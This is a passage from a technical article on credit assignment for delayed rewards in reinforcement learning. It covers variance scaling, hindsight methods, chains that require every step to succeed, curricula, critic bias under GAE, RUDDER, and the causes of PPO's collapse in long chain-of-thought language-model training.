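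The TVT agent learned to search for the coloured square despite a variance of 630, and learned faster than memory agents whose apples were worth nothing. It also coped with a 60-second apple phase and with a five-phase task in which a key opens a door to a coloured square that the agent must match later. In another task, the agent could touch objects in phase 1 to learn which ones would be valuable. The TVT agent swept the room and usually touched all three objects, while the memory agent without TVT walked into the same corner every time and touched about one.

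The artificial rewards introduce bias, because an agent may recall a moment that had nothing to do with the reward. On tasks that don't require long-term credit assignment, the agent with TVT mostly did as well as the same agent without it, but slightly worse on some. Hung and colleagues call the method heuristic and note that it learns slowly.

"Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value" attributes the difficulty ultimately to discounting, but its results indicate that variance contributes at least as much. In Key-to-Door, the undiscounted agents gave the late reward its full weight, yet they learned to pick up the key only when the apple rewards varied little. Discounting removes that variance, but it also removes the late reward. TVT works because it discounts the apple rewards and restores the late reward through a separate mechanism.

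### How noise grows with the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, derived how fast the noise grows as an algorithm counts rewards further into the future. They defined the horizon h by γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). At h = 1, γ is 0 and only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.99, h is 199, about twice the effective horizon used earlier. They set λ to 1, so the advantage estimate uses observed later rewards instead of the critic's predictions of them.

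Their result assumes independent time steps, meaning that each new state is a fresh draw unaffected by earlier states or actions. An action then influences only its immediate reward, and every later reward in the return is pure noise. The derivation has three steps:

1. The critic learns the average of the later rewards, so subtracting its prediction leaves only their random deviation from that average.
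2. The discounted deviations are independent, so their variances add up to (γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) × Var(r), where Var(r) is the variance of a single reward. In terms of h, this equals ¼(h + 1/h − 2) × Var(r).
3. The score multiplies this deviation, so the variance of the update is approximately Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2), where Σ and Π do not depend on h.

Σ is the variance the task would have with immediate rewards only, and Π measures the variance added by imperfect credit assignment. The 1/h term is negligible unless the horizon is very short, so the variance is approximately a constant plus an amount proportional to h. At γ = 0.99, the later rewards add as much noise to the return as about 49 undiscounted rewards would.

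The proof is a sketch with informal approximations, as its authors state, but it yields the testable prediction that the amount of experience needed to reach a given level of performance should also be an affine function of h. Multiplying the batch size by some factor compensates for multiplying the variance by the same factor.

To test this, Hilton and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At each step, the agent sees a random digit and receives 1 point for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The agent's label doesn't affect later digits, so the best behaviour is the same at every horizon. They trained networks of several sizes with h from 1 to 256 and counted the interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy.

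The counts were close to linear in h, though the fit was poorer for short horizons and for larger networks. At very short horizons, the agents needed fewer interactions as h increased, which the theory does not predict. The researchers suspect a problem with the training settings, such as the learning-rate schedule.

No reward in this task is delayed, so the experiment measures only how much extra experience an algorithm needs when it takes into account distant rewards that carry no information about the action. This extra experience grows linearly with the horizon, not exponentially, so doubling an already long horizon roughly doubles the total experience needed. Unlike the digit task, most real tasks have time steps that depend on one another and require the agent to explore. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether any realistic task has a horizon long enough to make the part of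 the total that doesn't depend on the horizon negligible. They speculate that in general the experience needed depends on how late rewards arrive relative to the actions the agent is currently learning, and that γ sets only an upper limit.

### Assigning credit in hindsight

Discounting reduces noise by assuming that distant rewards matter less. A better filter would remove the rewards that an action did not influence and keep the ones it did, regardless of timing. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) proposes one. The method estimates how likely it is that the policy chose an action earlier, given what happened later, which reverses the usual prediction from actions to outcomes.

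Let h(a | s, u) be the probability that the policy took action a in state s, given that outcome u followed k steps later. (This h is a probability and has no connection with the horizon above.) The method divides it by the policy's ordinary probability π(a | s) and uses the ratio to weight the reward for each available action, including those the policy did not take:

Σₐ ∇π(a | s) × ( h(a | s, u) / π(a | s) ) × reward.

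If the outcome carries no information about the action, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1 for every action. The gradients of the action probabilities sum to zero, so the reward drops out of the update in every episode, whereas under the basic estimator an irrelevant reward cancels only on average over many episodes.

This calculation for the A/B example uses the observed reward as the outcome and assumes that no incidental reward arrives in the same step as the two rewards that depend on the action. An incidental reward is equally likely after A and B, so it contributes nothing. The reward of 2 at step k occurs only after B, so the hindsight probability of B is 1 and the ratio is 2. An episode with B then contributes +1 to θ and an episode with A contributes −0.5. The average is still 0.25, but the variance falls from 25.56 to 0.56, and a batch of 100 episodes points towards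 B more than 99.9% of the time.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a related method, with a baseline that depends on later events. It compares the return with an estimate of what another action would have earned under the same external circumstances. In the A/B example, this would mean subtracting the incidental rewards themselves as well as the 1.5. The subtraction adds no bias, because those rewards do not depend on the action, and it leaves no variance.

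#### Learning the hindsight probabilities

These gains assume exact hindsight probabilities, but a practical system has to learn them. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as an ordinary supervised learning task, in which a network predicts the action from the earlier state and the later outcome. However, the correct probabilities change whenever the policy does. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* found that exact hindsight probabilities clearly beat the standard method on all the tasks it tested, but learned estimates lagged behind the changing policy. Training the estimator on episodes from a different policy could make this problem worse. Having the network predict only a correction to the policy's current probabilities helped.

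The choice of outcome also affects the noise. The original method can use a later state, but a state often contains a record of the earlier action. If an agent is still carrying an umbrella at noon, its state shows what it decided that morning, so the hindsight probability of that decision is 1. The method then multiplies every reward that follows by the ordinary score and becomes as noisy as REINFORCE. In 2023, Meulemans and colleagues proposed Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), which can use the later reward as the outcome and so ignores traces of the action that don't affect reward.

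#### Noisy immediate rewards

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in COCOA. COCOA applies hindsight weights only to rewards delayed by one step or more, and still multiplies the immediate reward by the score. If immediate rewards are mostly noise, every action in the episode adds that noise to the update.

They demonstrated the problem on a 50-step task named after the umbrella example. Only the first action matters, and it determines whether the final reward is +0.02 or −0.02. Every earlier step gives either −0.08 or +0.12 at random. The random rewards in an episode have a combined standard deviation of about 0.7, which is about 35 times the size of the final reward. Even with exact hindsight probabilities, COCOA learned much more slowly than Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), a version that also weights the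 immediate reward.

The same difference appears in a single choice between two actions with average rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. Over 1,000 samples, with both actions equally likely, COCOA's update had a variance of 5.99, compared with 0.11 for R-HCA. A reward of 7, for example, is only slightly more likely after the better action, so R-HCA gives it hindsight weights close to 1 and most of it cancels. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, with exact hindsight probabilities, R-HCA is never noisier than COCOA in one-step problems or when the only reward comes at the end. In other tasks, COCOA can be less noisy. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* had already found in 2022 that weighting the observed immediate reward, or ignoring it, could improve on the original hindsight method.

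Another of their tasks, Planned Catch, varies delay and noise independently. The agent moves a paddle to catch a piece of fruit falling through a grid 40 rows high, and receives +1 for a catch or −1 for a miss. The paddle responds only during the first L steps, so a smaller L means a longer wait between the last useful action and the result. Each step before the last gives a random reward of +κ or −κ. The researchers compared the hindsight methods with a standard actor-critic method using λ = 0.8.

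| | Low noise (κ = 0.5) | High noise (κ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Control ends early (L = 4) | Not among the settings where R-HCA clearly trailed | Actor-critic fails almost entirely; R-HCA does well |
| Control lasts to the end (L = 40) | Actor-critic ahead of R-HCA | Actor-critic competitive with R-HCA |

At low noise, the actor-critic method performed best at nearly every value of L. It failed almost completely only when the commitment came early and noise was high. This agrees with the variance calculation, although errors in the critic may also have contributed.

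R-HCA performed about equally well across these settings, even when the task became easier. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with frequent informative rewards, all the hindsight methods performed far worse than the actor-critic method. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that a network cannot infer which action produced the reward there because the reward depends on too many things at once, including speed, tilt and leg contact. When the hindsight probabilities are wrong, the weights no longer separate relevant rewards from irrelevant ones.

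## Can the expected signal from a delayed reward almost vanish?

The expected signal can almost vanish if the reward depends on later steps that the policy usually gets wrong. An early action then earns the delayed reward only if the steps in between also succeed, so its expected gradient is multiplied by the probability that they do. This happens even with γ = 1 and no incidental rewards. It lowers the signal-to-noise ratio mainly by shrinking the numerator, whereas the noise in the previous section increased the denominator.

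### A chain in which every step must succeed

*h1* derives the ratio for an episode that pays 1 at the end if every step was right and 0 otherwise. For any one step, let q be the probability that the policy gets it right once it arrives there, S the probability that it gets every earlier step right, and T the probability that it then gets every later step right. The expected return is S × q × T. If the weights that govern this step affect only q, the expected gradient is

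S × T × ∇q.

If the step earned its reward of 1 immediately, the gradient would be S × ∇q. Delaying the reward until the end of the chain therefore reduces the gradient by a factor of T.

The noise depends on what can happen in an episode:

| Outcome | Probability | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails before this step | 1 − S | 0 | 0 |
| Gets this step wrong | S(1 − q) | −∇q / (1 − q) | 0 |
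| Gets this step right, fails later | Sq(1 − T) | ∇q / q | 0 |
| Gets this step and all later ones right | SqT | ∇q / q | 1 |

With the average return SqT as the baseline, each outcome contributes its score times (reward − SqT). Dividing the squared average of these contributions by their variance cancels ∇q and gives, for one episode,

SNR = STq(1 − q) / [ (1 − q) + SqT × (Sq − 3(1 − q)) ].

When full success is rare, the ratio is close to SqT, the probability of getting the whole chain right.

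### Rare success or long delay?

The following ratios are for steps that each succeed with probability 0.9, except in the last row, where every step after the first is certain to succeed.

| Step | Delay to reward | Ratio per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Only step of a 1-step chain | 0 | 0.14 |
| First step of a 5-step chain | 4 | 0.13 |
| First step of a 50-step chain | 49 | 0.005 |
| Last step of a 50-step chain | 0 | 0.005 |
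| First step of a 50-step chain, later steps certain | 49 | 0.14 |

In the 5-step chain, the first step's expected gradient is a third smaller than with an immediate reward, but the variance falls too, so the ratio hardly changes. In the 50-step chain, the expected gradient is 0.6% of its size with an immediate reward. The policy completes the chain in about one episode in 200, so about 60% of batches of 100 episodes contain no success.

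The last step of the 50-step chain is rewarded immediately, but its ratio is almost the same as the first step's because the policy seldom gets that far. If the later steps always succeed, the first step regains its full ratio despite a delay of 49 steps. The signal in such a chain is weak because full success is rare, and the delay of any one action makes no difference by itself.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) also supports this explanation. In one of its tasks, a model solves n independent arithmetic puzzles and earns a reward only if all of them are right. If each puzzle succeeds with probability p, the paper's signal-to-noise ratio falls in proportion to p^(n/2). That ratio is the square root of the one used in this section, so the result agrees with that of *h1*. If the model instead receives a single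 reward based on the fraction of puzzles it solved, the ratio falls only as 1/√n under the paper's assumptions. This reward also covers the whole episode without singling out any step, but the model can earn some of it without solving every puzzle.

### The A/B choice when B can fail

Suppose that in the A/B example, B's reward of 2 arrives only if the policy gets each of the k steps after its choice right, with probability q each time. The expected update becomes

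p(1 − p) × (2qᵏ − 1),

which is the formula for discounting with q in place of γ, so the update turns towards A at the same delays as before.

This update is still unbiased. B is worth less than A to a policy that will probably fail to collect B's reward. Unlike γ, q can rise during training, and at a delay of 50 steps the update starts to favour B once q exceeds about 0.986. But the policy may stop choosing B before then, and so stop practising the steps that would make B worthwhile. A later section covers this risk.

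### A curriculum of longer chains

If rare success is the problem, training on short chains first should help, because each skill the policy masters makes success on the next length more common. *h1* proves that when a policy trains on full chains of H steps from the start, the batch size needed for a useful update grows exponentially with H, and the improvement from even a noise-free update shrinks exponentially. With a curriculum that adds a step only once the policy is reliable at the previous ones, the required batch size grows only in proportion to H. The proof assumes that each step has some weights of its own and that the policy doesn't forget earlier skills.

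To test the idea, the researchers linked problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Only the final answer earned a reward. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a small language model, for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. At each step, the model produced 16 answers to one problem. The comparison runs used the same amount of computation.

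| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

As predicted, training only on chains of five did not improve accuracy on them. If every such chain had a 3.6% chance of success, all 16 answers would be wrong more than half the time, leaving no successful answer to reinforce. The curriculum also improved accuracy on the next length before the model had trained on it. After the model had trained on chains of up to three problems, its accuracy on chains of four had risen from 6.7% to 15.6%.

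The theory does not fully explain two results. If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems should solve about 69% of pairs, but the starting model solved only 35%. The curriculum therefore taught more than reliability on single problems, because the model also had to learn to carry intermediate answers forward. The random mix is harder to explain. Under the theory, it should have been about H times slower than the curriculum, yet it made the model worse than the starting model at every chain length of two or more.

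Mixing lengths is not harmful in general. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, trained the same model on systems of equations with a reward for the final answer. On problems of difficulty 15, it reached 52.9% accuracy after training only on that difficulty and 96.2% after training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15. A mix of 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it had no problems as hard as the test problems. The mix in *h1* therefore probably failed because of something particular to that experiment.

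The curriculum's benefit also varied between models. With Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, a curriculum of up to three problems raised accuracy on pairs from 11.8% to 35.3%. With a larger Qwen model and harder mathematics, accuracy on chains of four rose from 26.0% to 31.4% after curriculum training and to 29.0% after ordinary training on single problems.

### Exponentially small gradients

A more general theorem comes from Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. It concerns a row of H + 2 states and makes these assumptions:

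- Every episode starts at the first state, and only the last one gives a reward.
- Each state offers four actions, and the policy chooses the one that leads towards the reward with a probability below ¼.
- The weights are the action probabilities themselves, and none of them is exactly 0 or 1.
- The discount factor is H/(H + 1).

The length of the gradient is then at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 600, this is less than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's return is at least 75 below the best possible. As stated, the theorem covers the gradient only for H above about 560. At this γ, a reward at the far end keeps about 37% of its weight, so discounting does not explain the tiny gradient.

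The bound applies to the exact gradient, so larger batches would not remove the problem. In practice, a policy that explores at random would almost never reach the reward, so its estimated gradient would nearly always be zero. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms that explore systematically solve the same task with an amount of experience that grows only polynomially with H.

The same paper also proves that gradient ascent on the action probabilities reaches a near-optimal policy in a polynomial number of updates if training episodes start often enough in the states that an optimal policy visits. This helps because an episode that starts near the reward needs only a few correct steps to collect it.

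### Exponential time to converge

But good starting states do not always help. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) study softmax policies, which turn unrestricted weights into probabilities, as language models do. They assume exact gradients, episodes that start in every state equally often, and an initial policy that chooses evenly among its actions. They also assume that the discount factor γ is above 0.96, the learning rate η is below (1 − γ)²/5, and the number of states n is at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶.

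Under these assumptions, they construct tasks with at most three actions per state in which training needs at least

(c₁/η) × n^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

updates to bring the average shortfall in return down to 0.07. The constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on the task, but because their values are unspecified, the formula does not give a number of updates for a particular γ.

The task is a chain in which the number of updates needed to learn each main state is at least about the number needed for the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places later takes about 32,000, and the state two places after that takes about 5.6 million. A state's best action is worthwhile only once the policy behaves well in the states that action leads to. Until then, training can make the action less likely. Recovery is slow because a softmax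 update is proportional to the action's current probability.

This worst-case example was built to be difficult, and it limits only how fast the policy learns. Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best discounted return when the gradients are exact, the learning rate is small enough and episodes can start in every state. They also show that natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to cancel the effect of how often the policy visits a state, needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to come within ε of the optimum. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 200,000 updates, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of PPO, a related method. With sampled data, though, the policy would still have to visit a state to learn which actions are good there.

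### Why the effect fades

The success-probability factor depends on the current policy, so its effect weakens as the policy improves. The table applies the formula from *h1* to the first step of a 50-step chain at different levels of reliability.

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Ratio if rewarded at once | Ratio if rewarded at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | 0.44 | 0.000014 |
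| 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 0.0103 | 0.0102 |

At 0.8, the ratio for the immediate reward is about 30,000 times the ratio for the delayed one. At 0.99, the two ratios differ by less than 1%, and both are low because the policy rarely makes a mistake at this step and so has few failures to learn from.

Language models are usually pretrained on large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. Without pretraining, a model choosing evenly among 50,000 word-pieces would produce a particular ten-piece answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. The starting model in *h1* could already solve most single problems and a few chains of five, so reinforcement learning had some successes to reinforce from the start.

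Even after pretraining, the gradient from a final reward can nearly vanish if the task is long enough. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies simplified language models that can already carry out single steps. It proves that training on final rewards alone teaches these models to combine steps up to a critical length, beyond which the gradient is nearly zero.

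Ran-Milo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a one-layer model that follows a chain of n links and starts with a slight preference for moving forwards. If every training problem requires at least a fixed fraction of n steps, the model's behaviour barely changes for a training time exponential in n. But if a constant share of the problems are short, the training time needed grows only as n², provided the lengths of the others meet a technical condition. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) also proves that gradually increasing the depth of reasoning avoids exponential complexity.

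The same difficulty arises in training research agents. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes an agent that may use search and other tools for up to 75 turns. Training starts with a lower limit and raises it as the agent improves, because early on the extra turns mostly prolong attempts that are already failing.

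## What do learned value estimates do to delayed rewards?

A critic's prediction replaces the noisy later rewards, so an early action can get credit for a delayed reward with far less noise than if the full return were used. But the critic's errors can also bias the update towards quick rewards. If its prediction leaves out a late reward, the action that earned it gets little or no credit.

### How value travels backwards

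The critic has to learn its predictions from the same delayed rewards. Temporal-difference learning, the standard method, compares each prediction with the next one. After every step it computes the temporal-difference error,

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is the reward just received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. It then adds a fraction of this error to V(sₜ). The critic doesn't have to wait for the end of the episode, but news of a late reward moves back only one state per visit.

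In a version of the A/B example without the incidental rewards, B's reward of 2 arrives after three steps. The policy passes through three waiting states after choosing B. The critic's value estimates start at zero, and each update corrects half of the error.

| Episodes with B | Prediction in the last waiting state | In the middle one | Right after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
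| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.31 |

An update that relies entirely on the critic's prediction one step after the choice gives B no credit in the first two episodes. It starts to favour B only once the prediction in the right-hand column exceeds 1, A's reward. The number of episodes with B needed for this is roughly the delay divided by the fraction corrected, so a delay of 100 steps and a fraction of 0.1 would require about 1,000. Meanwhile, the policy moves towards A and produces fewer episodes with B.

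### Blending predictions and observed rewards

Generalized advantage estimation uses the same errors to update the policy. Without discounting, its estimate of an action's advantage is

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + … up to the end of the episode.

With discounting, γ multiplies V(sₜ₊₁) inside each error, and the weights become powers of γλ. Language-model training commonly sets γ to 1 to avoid penalising long answers, which leaves λ as the only control over bias and variance (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2025, *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*).

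At λ = 0, only the first error remains, so the estimate consists of one observed reward and two predictions. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate is Gₜ − V(sₜ), the full return minus a baseline. A poor critic then makes the update noisier but not biased.

### The A/B choice with a blind critic and an exact one

Suppose the critic outputs zero everywhere. Each error is then just the reward at that step, so λ shrinks delayed rewards exactly as γ would. B's reward contributes 2λᵏ and A's contributes 1, which makes the expected update

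p(1 − p) × (2λᵏ − 1).

At λ = 0.95, B's reward has a weight of 1.03 at a delay of 13 steps and 0.98 at 14. The update favours A at delays of 14 steps or more, even though γ is 1.

An exact critic never causes this reversal. As soon as the policy chooses B, the prediction includes the coming 2 points, so the first error contains B's full value. Later errors average zero, so their weight under λ doesn't affect the expected update, which is p(1 − p) at every delay and every λ.

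The next table compares the two critics at even odds and a delay of 100 steps. Each step, starting with the choice itself, adds an independent incidental reward with mean 0 and variance 1.

| λ | Expected update, critic at zero | Expected update, exact critic | Batches of 100 episodes that point towards B, exact critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | −0.247 | +0.25 | 94% |
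| 0.99 | −0.067 | +0.25 | 78% |
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 69% |

With an exact critic, lowering λ only removes noise. With a blind critic, it turns the update the wrong way.

Most critics fall between these extremes. Let d be how much more the critic predicts during the wait after B than during the wait after A. The correct difference is 2. The update favours B whenever

d + λᵏ(2 − d) > 1.

If d is 0.8, the reversal at λ = 0.95 comes at 35 steps instead of 14. If d is above 1, it doesn't happen at any delay. The critic's estimates can therefore be inexact, as long as they distinguish the two waits. A critic that predicts the correct average for both has d = 0, so the reversal comes as early as it does with a critic stuck at zero.

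When λ is below 1, the critic's errors affect the update, and they can also favour late rewards. If B's reward were only 0.5 and the critic still predicted a difference of 2, the update at a delay of 14 steps would wrongly favour B. A γ below 1, by contrast, always counts against late rewards. The critic's errors favour quick rewards when it has not yet learned about the late ones, which is likely early in training.

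### RUDDER: paying the reward when the prediction changes

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that in temporal-difference learning, the number of updates needed to correct the bias in value estimates can grow exponentially with the delay. It also proves that in Monte Carlo learning, which averages full observed returns, a delayed reward can increase the variance of exponentially many estimates, because each state on any path to the reward needs its own average.

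The exponential result for temporal-difference learning applies only to some tasks. In the A/B example, every episode with B passes through the same waiting states, so the learning time grows only in proportion to the delay. Learning is slower when chance or exploration spreads episodes over many states and the agent rarely revisits any of them.

Their method, RUDDER, removes the delay by moving rewards earlier. After each step, a recurrent network predicts the episode's total return from the steps so far, and RUDDER replaces the original rewards with the changes in this prediction. In the A/B example, a well-trained network predicts 2 right after action B and 1 right after action A, so each action receives its full reward immediately. An extra reward at the end corrects for any prediction error and keeps each episode's total the same, so the best policy doesn't change even if the network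 predicts badly.

Two of the three artificial tasks set a quick reward against a larger late one:

- In a grid world, an agent can run from a bomb and collect small rewards along the way. It can also walk to the bomb first, at a small cost per step, for an even chance of 1,000 points at the end.
- In a task called Trace-Back, moving up and then right costs 50 points at once and earns 150 points at step 20. Any other opening earns 50 points at once and nothing later.
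- In the remaining task, the first move selects one half of a branching tree, and a random path through that half then determines the final reward.

The researchers measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best return, over 100 trials per delay. RUDDER was significantly faster than every alternative on all three tasks, and its advantage over temporal-difference learning appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. The experiments measured learning speed, and the agents used tables of action values instead of policy gradients. The results therefore show how slowly a critic can learn about a late reward, but not which policy a policy-gradient method would eventually learn.

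Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested PPO with RUDDER added on Atari video games. The combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 of 52 games and had the higher final score on 29, which is close to an even split. The gains were larger on four games they chose for their delayed rewards, such as Bowling, where they did three training runs per game. They warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, that its network has trouble with very long sequences, and that prediction errors can create spurious rewards.

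More recent research on language models uses the same quantity, the change in predicted return from one step to the next. Tran and colleagues estimate it without a learned critic by sampling several answers to the same question and treating them as a tree that branches wherever the answers diverge. The value of a partial answer is the average score of the answers that begin with it. At each branch, the token chosen gets extra credit or blame according to the change in value. With this method, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, reached 91.0% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 87.4% with PPO. The method works only where sampled answers share a beginning, because after the last branch the value of a partial answer is just the score of the one answer that contains it.

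### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

Language models that reason at length may write thousands of tokens, or word-pieces, before receiving a single reward for the final answer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that standard PPO fails on such tasks. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and less accurate. The researchers traced the failure to two faults in the critic.

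One fault comes from λ, which PPO usually sets to 0.95. That value suited simulated robots and Atari games, where many noisy rewards add up over an episode. The critic often learns from targets built with the same λ, so the final reward's weight in a token's target is λ raised to the power of the token's distance from the end. At λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.6% at 100 tokens and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own predictions, so if those start out wrong for early tokens, the final reward provides almost no direct correction.

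The other fault is in the critic's starting values. Engineers often initialise the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers. It tends to score unfinished answers lower, so its predictions rise as an answer gets longer, regardless of content. Each rise produces a positive temporal-difference error, and these errors add up, inflating the advantages of early tokens. The researchers attribute the shortening to these advantages, since the automatic checker that awarded the reward had no evident bias towards short answers.

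They proposed a remedy for each fault. In value pretraining, the policy stays fixed while the critic learns from the observed final rewards. In decoupled generalized advantage estimation, the critic trains with λ = 1 while the policy keeps λ = 0.95. At λ = 1, the critic learns by ordinary regression on the final outcome, as RUDDER's network does, so the final reward updates earlier value estimates directly instead of passing back through them one step at a time.

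The paper reports that the two remedies together raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 5.6 to 49.0. However, the 5.6 comes from runs limited to about 8,000 tokens, and the 49.0 from a run that allowed about 16,000. At the shorter limit, the scores were as follows.

| Training method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5.6 |
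| Value pretraining without decoupling | 29.4 |
| Both remedies | 41.9 |

On these figures, value pretraining accounts for 23.8 of the 36.3 points gained, or about two thirds, and decoupling adds the other 12.5. The starting-value bias therefore seems to have done more harm than the decay of the reward. The collapse in answer length also disappeared after value pretraining, which supports the explanation that this bias caused it.

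This division is uncertain. The paper reports no result for decoupling without pretraining, and the effects of the two remedies may overlap, because a critic with good starting values has less left to learn from distant rewards. The middle row's λ is also unclear. Three of its four benchmark scores exactly match those of another run with λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic. If the two share a configuration, the last 12.5 points measure the benefit of a lower λ for the policy, not the effect of reward decay in the critic's targets.

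A separate comparison kept the critic at λ = 1 and varied only the policy's λ.

| Policy's λ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |

The policy learned better at λ = 0.95 than at λ = 1, although at 0.95 the final reward has practically no direct weight for a token 1,000 places earlier. The useful signal for early tokens must therefore have come through the critic's predictions. This agrees with the exact-critic case in the A/B example, where a lower λ reduces noise and has no drawback.

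Yuan and colleagues also argue that an arbitrary value function adds no further bias to the policy update. This holds for the baseline, V(sₜ), because it doesn't depend on the action. But when λ is below 1, the estimate also includes predictions for later states, which do depend on the action. Errors in those predictions can reverse the update, as the A/B example with the blind critic shows.

### Where the critic's errors enter

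Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, derive the bias directly. If ε(s) is the critic's error in state s, the bias of the estimated advantage at the first step is

−ε(s₀) + (1 − λ) × [ ε(s₁) + λε(s₂) + λ²ε(s₃) + … ].

The first error comes from the baseline and is the same for every action. All the others are multiplied by 1 − λ, so they vanish at λ = 1.

Their method keeps λ below 1 but uses fewer predictions in the estimate. It divides an answer into segments, starting a new one wherever the model wrote a token it had given a probability below 0.2, on the theory that such tokens mark a new step in the reasoning. A reward's weight is multiplied by λ only at these boundaries. If one token in 50 began a segment, then at λ = 0.95 a reward 1,000 tokens away would keep about 36% of its weight.

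Gong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each method, pretraining the critic in every PPO run, and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests. Segmental estimation scored 40.98, PPO with λ = 1 scored 38.76, and a version of PPO that raises λ for longer answers scored 38.89. That version sets λ = 1 − 1/(0.2 × length), which gives the final reward a direct weight of about 0.7% at the first token, whatever the length of the answer.

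To check their advantage estimates, the researchers estimated true values by generating 32 continuations from each end of a segment. Their advantage estimates correlated better with this reference than those from ordinary generalized advantage estimation did at any λ they tried. They also prove that longer segments tighten an upper bound on the bias, but the proof assumes segments of equal length. Equal segments did not improve learning efficiency in preliminary experiments, so boundary placement must matter in a way the theorem does not capture.

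Wang, Li and colleagues (October 2026), in *TPPO*, tested whether PPO critics detect which parts of an answer help or hurt. They took nine points along each answer, generated up to 128 continuations from each point, and used the share of correct ones as the true value. They then checked how often the critic correctly predicted whether the true value rose or fell between neighbouring points. The critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic predicted a rise of about 4 points.

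This kind of error matters in the A/B example, because a critic that is right on average but cannot distinguish the two waits does not help there. The reference values contain sampling noise, so the measurements are imperfect, but the result was much the same when Wang and colleagues counted only changes larger than one standard error.

Their alternative critic, TPPO, outputs one number per token and adds these numbers up to predict value. When the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, the value of a partial answer is its probability of ending correctly. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability in successful continuations to its probability in failed ones. If the odds are even and a token is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones, the chance of success rises to 75%. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications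 into additions, which is why the critic can add.

Compared with PPO, TPPO raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 34.6 to 41.6 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5 to 45.9 for an 8-billion-parameter one. In a controlled comparison that held the policy fixed, however, its critic predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. TPPO's advantage estimates improved more clearly, agreeing in sign with the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's at the last four checkpoints.

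The main TPPO experiments used λ = 1, where critic errors cannot bias the expected update. The gains there must therefore come from less noise and steadier training, and are not evidence that ordinary PPO favoured early rewards. TPPO also did better than PPO in runs with λ = 0.95 and λ = 0, where critic errors can bias the update.

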